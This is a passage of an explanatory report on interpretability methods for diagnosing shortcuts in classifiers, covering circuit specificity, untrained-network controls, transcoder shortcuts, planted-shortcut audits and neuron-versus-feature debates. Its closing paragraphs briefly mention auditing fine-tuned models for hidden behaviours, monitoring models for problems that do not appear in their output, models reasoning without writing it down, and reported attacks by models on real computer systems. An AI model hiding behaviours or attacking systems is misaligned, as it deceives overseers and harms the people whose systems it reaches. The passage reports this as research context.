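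Suppose a researcher extracts one circuit from biographies of men and a different one from biographies of women. Given the evidence above, the difference alone would not show that the classifier treats the groups differently. The researcher would also have to run each circuit on the other group's biographies, and it would help to repeat the search and keep only the connections that recur.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common method of scoring circuits can overstate their accuracy. If a circuit contains one connection from an attention head to a later layer, the method keeps all of that head's outgoing connections during the evaluation. This raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections in the circuit.

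### Circuits that matter for every task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured two properties that the usual tests leave out. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if those parts matter more for that task than parts from other tasks' circuits do. They tested five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

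For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons inside the MLP layers. To measure specificity, they calculated

gap = (accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits)

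The table shows the results for two ways of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| Parts and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. One reason is that these circuits consisted largely of MLP layers that seem necessary for nearly everything the model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

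A gap near zero could also arise if both ablations destroyed the model's accuracy. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with a gentler intervention, replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros, and reached the same conclusions.

On most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and layers did more damage than ablating random components of the same kinds, so a matched random control, one of the six checks used in this report, would not have revealed the lack of specificity. Someone who claims to have found a shortcut circuit should also ablate it while the model performs an unrelated task, and ablate an unrelated circuit while the model uses the shortcut. In the Laya experiment, for instance, ablating the top 80 heads suppressed the shortcut but also ruined ordinary accuracy.

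The choice of method affected a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did. Overlap is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At the level of heads and layers, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Two teams could therefore describe quite different circuits for the same shortcut just because they used different methods.

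Some shortcuts may be easier cases than these six tasks, because a pronoun or an email header looks much the same in every input, so the neurons that detect it may recur more often. Li and Subramani did not test such a task.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for chance matches.

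*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no mechanism for judging film reviews. Yet saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

In one experiment, linear probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing. The team also gave BERT new random weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. At no layer did probes on the trained model do significantly better than probes on the random versions. Random layers scramble the information about which words a review contains but don't erase it, so a probe can still find signs of a word like "dreadful".

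The test is simple to calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05. With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. Some findings pass the test. For example, probes on BERT's middle layers still beat the random versions at labeling words by part of speech.

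The paper recommends several controls besides random weights. Researchers can randomise a single block of the network, rotate its activations, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version. Each control rules out a different alternative explanation, and most take little compute because they don't require training another network.

The untrained-network control is also relevant to several probes in earlier sections. Fomin's classifier nearly always identified a prompt's source dataset, but an untrained network might preserve enough formatting for a probe to do about as well. That would mean the language model had not needed to learn anything about datasets. A detector built on the model could still rely on dataset differences, because a classifier can use a cue that is visible in the raw input.

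Interventions also need controls. The failures the paper lists include circuit searches and tests of candidate algorithms that succeeded on random networks. A convincing circuit should therefore explain the trained network better than circuits found by the same search explain untrained copies.

### How a transcoder can skip a step

Attribution graphs can also be wrong because the transcoders they usually rely on may not compute outputs the way the original network does. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Training rewards accurate predictions and few active features, but it does not reward taking the same steps as the original network.

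Suppose layer 1 of a malware detector recognises a certificate and outputs "known publisher", and layer 2 reads that signal and outputs "harmless". A faithful replacement needs two active features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature that detects the certificate and writes both outputs. Training favours this solution because it is just as accurate with half as many active features. The graph then shows the certificate leading directly to "harmless".

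This graph identifies the shortcut correctly but is misleading about how to remove it. If a developer suppressed the "known publisher" signal, the graph would predict no change in the verdict, but the shortcut would disappear in the real network. Measuring the transcoder's accuracy on ordinary files can't reveal the error, because the two routes give the same outputs on those files. To find it, the developer has to change the intermediate signal in the original network and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

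A transcoder that replaces only one layer can't skip a later one, but it may still compute the replaced layer's output differently from the original layer.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

The most direct way to evaluate a diagnostic method is to plant a shortcut and see whether the method finds it. The actor-name and biography experiments did this, but the researchers knew what they had planted. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the user does not know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on planted artefacts and tested three kinds of explanation, including saliency maps. The explanations were ineffective in this case, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some saliency methods also pointed to an artefact that the classifier did not use. These methods are older than most of the circuit tools described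 here, so the result is a reason for caution about circuit analysis but does not show that it fails in the same way.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted five shortcuts in sound classifiers. For one classifier, every training clip of applause also contained laughter, while the clips of other sounds did not. The team counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on clips without the extra sound. By that standard, the classifiers learned four of the five.

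The method silences parts of a clip to see which moments affect the classifier's answer, without examining the classifier's internals, and keeps the most important 10%. Six audio language models describe the sounds in those moments, and a text model extracts recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 clips. A concept counts if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

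| Sound | Planted sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concept reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none about clocks |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For wind, it gave only a vague description that a person would have to check by listening. One of the six audio models produced the expected concept every time when used alone, so the vote discarded a correct answer.

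The shortcuts were stronger than they appear in the table, where recall is the average of recall on the target sound and recall on all other sounds. The other clips were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the target sound, and recall on that sound must have fallen by twice as much as the average. For liquids, that is a drop of about 54 percentage points.

The method may have found the shortcuts partly by reporting sounds that occur together, whether or not the classifier uses them. Silencing a moment removes every sound in it, so if people laugh while others applaud, the audio models may report laughter even if the classifier responds only to the applause. The method correctly reported nothing for the clock, but that was the only planted sound that a classifier didn't use, and one case is too few to estimate the false positive rate. The method also reported "Explosion" for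 a classifier trained on applause without laughter, because the audio models misidentified the applause.

Bolaños and colleagues did not compare their method with circuit analysis, so the study does not show which would find more shortcuts.

### Neurons or learned features

Researchers also disagree about what a circuit's parts should be. Many turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

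In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread this evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image network in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. With later architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that this holds more widely. If it does, researchers can study a network's own parts and avoid the errors that an SAE or transcoder introduces.

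Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks incoherent from the topics that activate it, which include the writer of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it promotes "John" in both cases.

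That difference in method may help explain why volunteers in the biographies experiment found neurons much harder to interpret than SAE features. The networks in that experiment were also older.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, argues that only a small share of neurons matters for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the forum author inneratom-ai (2026), points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model. In that model, keeping the strongest 8% of the neurons in the parts tested increased the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the increase within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if every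 neuron has a clear meaning, someone explaining a large model's answer may have to read far more of them.

Using SAE features instead of neurons does not solve the problem of consistency. When Li and Subramani repeated their tests with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. A neuron or feature can have a clear meaning and still appear in the circuits of only a few inputs.

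For finding shortcuts, it matters more whether neurons or SAE features better help an analyst notice one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, with no need to train an SAE or collect labels. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Researchers could compare neurons and SAE features directly by repeating the biographies experiment on a newer model, giving each to a different group of analysts without telling either group about gender.

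Some large research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced such a change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar one at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on monitoring models for problems that do not appear in their output and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that recent incidents, including attacks by models on real computer systems, have created a need for investigations. Tracing one unwanted behaviour to its cause is much closer to diagnosing a shortcut than mapping a whole network is. It can succeed without a unique circuit if the explanation correctly predicts what a repair will do.
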